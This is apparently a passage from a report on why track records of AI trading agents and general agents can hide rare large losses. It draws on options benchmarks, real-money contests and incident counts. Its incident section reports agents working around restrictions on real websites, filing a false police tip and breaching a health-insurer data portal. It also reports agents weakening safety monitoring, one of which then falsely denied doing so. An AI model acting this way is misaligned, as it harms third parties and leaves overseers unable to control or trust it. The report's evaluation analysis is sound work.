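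The models evidently did not trade this way, since even the lowest yearly volatility among them on Polymarket was 30%. But the rules allowed it, and it would have scored well.

LiveOption gives agents the most freedom to take on tail risk. In one task, each model trades options that expire the same day, over 102 daily sessions. Policy B would have an 82% chance of finishing all 102 without a crash. Its average gain of 0.10% per session would put it fourth among the eight models, but it would typically lead on win rate, median return and the ratio of total gains to total losses. When Luo and colleagues applied more realistic trading costs, no model had a positive average return. If Policy B's gains were already net of those costs, it would also lead on average return.

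The tested agents mostly did the opposite of Policy B. Options lose value as they approach expiry, which costs the buyer and benefits the seller. Every model lost money to this effect in both short-term tasks, so the agents were mainly buying options. Across the two tasks, they had 38 unusually large gains and five unusually large losses. Most sessions ended in a loss, and a few big wins offset part of the losses.

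In another experiment, Luo and colleagues stopped three models from seeing their current positions. The average return rose by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while the average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. An evaluator who looked only at average returns might have kept the change without noticing the added risk.

### Options agents outside the benchmarks

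Agents that brokers and developers already offer may have more freedom than the ones in benchmarks. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems, including eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents. They found that 17 can trade without a human approving the order. Thirteen, including six of the brokers' interfaces, allow positions with unlimited possible losses. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, only four calculate the maximum loss in advance and enforce a limit on it.

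Wang and Saxena's example shows how easily an agent could take on hidden tail risk. The agent sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another at $95 for protection, which leaves it with a fee of $1 per share. On a contract for 100 shares, it can lose at most $400. Without the protective put, it could lose $9,900. The protection costs money every time and rarely pays out, so an agent that learned from its recent results would have a reason to drop it. Wang and Saxena note that the unprotected position looks better by win rate.

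A count of systems that can lose unlimited amounts also misses some positions with hidden tail risk. According to Robinhood's documentation, agents using its interface can sell a put only if they hold enough cash to cover it or buy another put as protection. This limits the loss, but an agent that sells a cash-covered put can still lose nearly all the cash it set aside.

AI options agents have almost no track record. Wang and Saxena found 215 public software projects for them, and 198 of those date from 2026.

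### Crashes and changing markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* provides the best evidence on how rankings change when markets fall. These are the average returns and ranks of its six models, with company names and dates hidden:

| Model | 2026 rally | 2022 decline | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1%, 1st | 0.4%, 2nd | 25.4%, 1st |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8%, 2nd | −3.7%, 4th | 0.9%, 6th |
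| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2%, 3rd | −5.3%, 5th | 16.9%, 2nd |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3%, 4th | −8.4%, 6th | 13.7%, 3rd |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4%, 5th | 1.4%, 1st | 7.4%, 5th |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6%, 6th | −1.6%, 3rd | 10.6%, 4th |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna came second in the rally and last in the year of the crash. Claude Haiku 5.5 came first in 2022, mainly because its returns barely depended on the market. The ranking is uncertain because each Claude model had only one run per period, and two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average.

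None of this looks like hidden tail risk. All six models lost less than the market in 2022. In 2020, the agents had on average 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they still had only 42% in shares. Lo's put-selling fund buys as prices fall, whereas these agents sold, which is closer to what someone who wanted insurance would do. Selling also made them miss much of the recovery.

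The same benchmark also reports CVaR for the worst 5% of days and the worst loss over five days, but it uses them to compare versions of an agent rather than to rank models. Agents without news earned about the same as agents with it, but their worst five-day loss was 0.8 percentage points larger. Giving agents news about the wrong companies had no measurable effect on either figure, so it's doubtful that reading the news made them safer. The comparison included seven risk measures, so one could also differ by chance.

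Models tested on past crashes may remember them. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. The memory may not have helped the model forecast, since showing it real company names didn't improve its forecasts. KTD-Fin's disguise seems to work better than most. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify disguised shares and dates, even the best model, with five guesses at each share, got both right in only 1.5% of cases.

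Synthetic markets avoid the problem because an agent cannot have memorized their crashes. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, ran a simple rule-based agent through 120 synthetic markets that differed in volatility, tails and sudden jumps.

Xue's system also logs every order that a separate risk check reduced or blocked. In a test with 51 stocks, language models proposed large holdings in companies whose prices tend to move together, giving a separate reason for each, and the risk check cut them back. The returns reflect only the reduced holdings, so an evaluator needs the log of the agent's original orders to see what it would do without the check. The same applies to LiveOption, which rejects orders that break its margin or position limits.

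### Contests with real money

The best-known real-money contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1. In its first season, which ended in November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures. These contracts have no expiry date and let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money, so an agent could lose far more, and faster, than in most of the simulated benchmarks.

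Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that four of the six agents lost between 31% and 63%, while Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%. Together the six lost about $16,800 of their $60,000. Nof1 attributed much of the early damage to trading costs, as agents traded too often for small gains. These losses were frequent and visible, so the contest provides little evidence about hidden ones.

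Alpha Arena shows how much a ranking can depend on the day the contest ends. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* gives a snapshot from during the season, when DeepSeek led with a gain of 46%. By the end of the season, DeepSeek's account was worth 28% less than at the time of the snapshot.

Ross reports in *Zero alpha* that the agents made a decision about every three minutes, which adds up to roughly 7,000 decisions each in two weeks. All of those decisions came from the same two weeks in one market, so they provide little evidence about crashes.

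Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reviews the two seasons Alpha Arena had run by November 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a separate live trial, in which Qwen gained nearly 10% over six weeks and DeepSeek finished last with a 15% loss. Qwen did well in both trials and DeepSeek in only one, but two short contests aren't enough to tell skill from luck. An industry analyst consulted by ThinkAdvisor (2026) considers most public experiments of this kind too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

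Repeating a contest would help, but a live market can't be replayed. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the same model, given the same data, made very different trades from run to run, even with the randomness in its output minimized. A live contest with one run per model therefore records only one of the many trading histories each model could have produced.

### Incident reports

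General-purpose agents, which write code, browse websites and use other software, have no equivalent of a fund's monthly returns. The public record consists mostly of failures that developers have chosen to publish.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Fortune reported that one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

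OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, by Fortune's count. In one, according to Information Age, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

Working around a restriction can have the same pattern of gains and losses as Policy B. Suppose an agent meets a restriction in 5% of its tasks. It completes 95% of its tasks if it stops each time, and all of them if it works around every restriction. Suppose also that one workaround in 1,000 causes damage worth 10,000 completed tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the workarounds add 50 completions, but the expected damage is worth 500. There is still a 95% chance that no damage occurs, in which case an agent that works around every restriction will look better than one that stops.

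Unlike Policy B's clean record, which contains no trace of the danger, this agent's log would contain about 50 workarounds, nearly all of them harmless. An evaluator could count them without waiting for the harmful one, provided the log is complete, which it may not be. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had found two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so.

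Agents in use also differ from Policy B in who is harmed. Policy B eventually loses its own budget, so its record gets worse after a crash. When an agent sends a false tip to the police, the harm falls on the police, and the agent's completion rate may not change. The published cases show that agents sometimes work around restrictions, but because their impact has been mostly minimal so far, they are little help in estimating how large a rare loss could be.

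### Missing denominators and short lives

An evaluator can't turn a list of incidents into a failure rate without knowing how many times the agents ran, and incident reports often leave this out. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from 10,000 runs, the rate would be 0.19%, about the same as Policy B's crash rate. If they came from 10 million runs, it would be about 2 in a million. For workarounds, the most useful denominator is the number of times an agent met a restriction, since an agent that rarely meets one has few chances to work around it.

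The dates of incidents are also hard to interpret. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases occurred in May or June, which may be because the agents behaved worse in those months, because there were more agents, or because investigators looked harder at that period. The most recent months of any such list are also likely to be incomplete, because incidents can take months to come to light. The Philadelphia police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip, and the Australian government learned of the June breach only in September.

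Companies also decide what counts as an incident and which incidents to publish, so a company with a longer list may just be more candid. They also change the conditions after a failure. For example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should prevent similar incidents there. But a clean record under that restriction would be weak evidence of what the same models would do with access restored.

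A trading agent's track record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that small changes to the prompt affected how its models traded. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, adding one rule about holding cash cut an agent's maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points. A developer who changes the instructions like this has to start a new record.

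Models don't last long either. None of the 21 models that Yu and colleagues tested in autumn 2025 appears among the six in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, from November 2026. If a developer replaced a daily trading agent after a year, or about 250 episodes, Policy B would have a 61% chance of finishing with a clean record. Running many copies at once would produce more episodes, but if they all traded in the same market during the same calm year, none would go through a crash. Combining the records of successive models would cover more years, but would help only if the newer models had the same weaknesses as the older ones.
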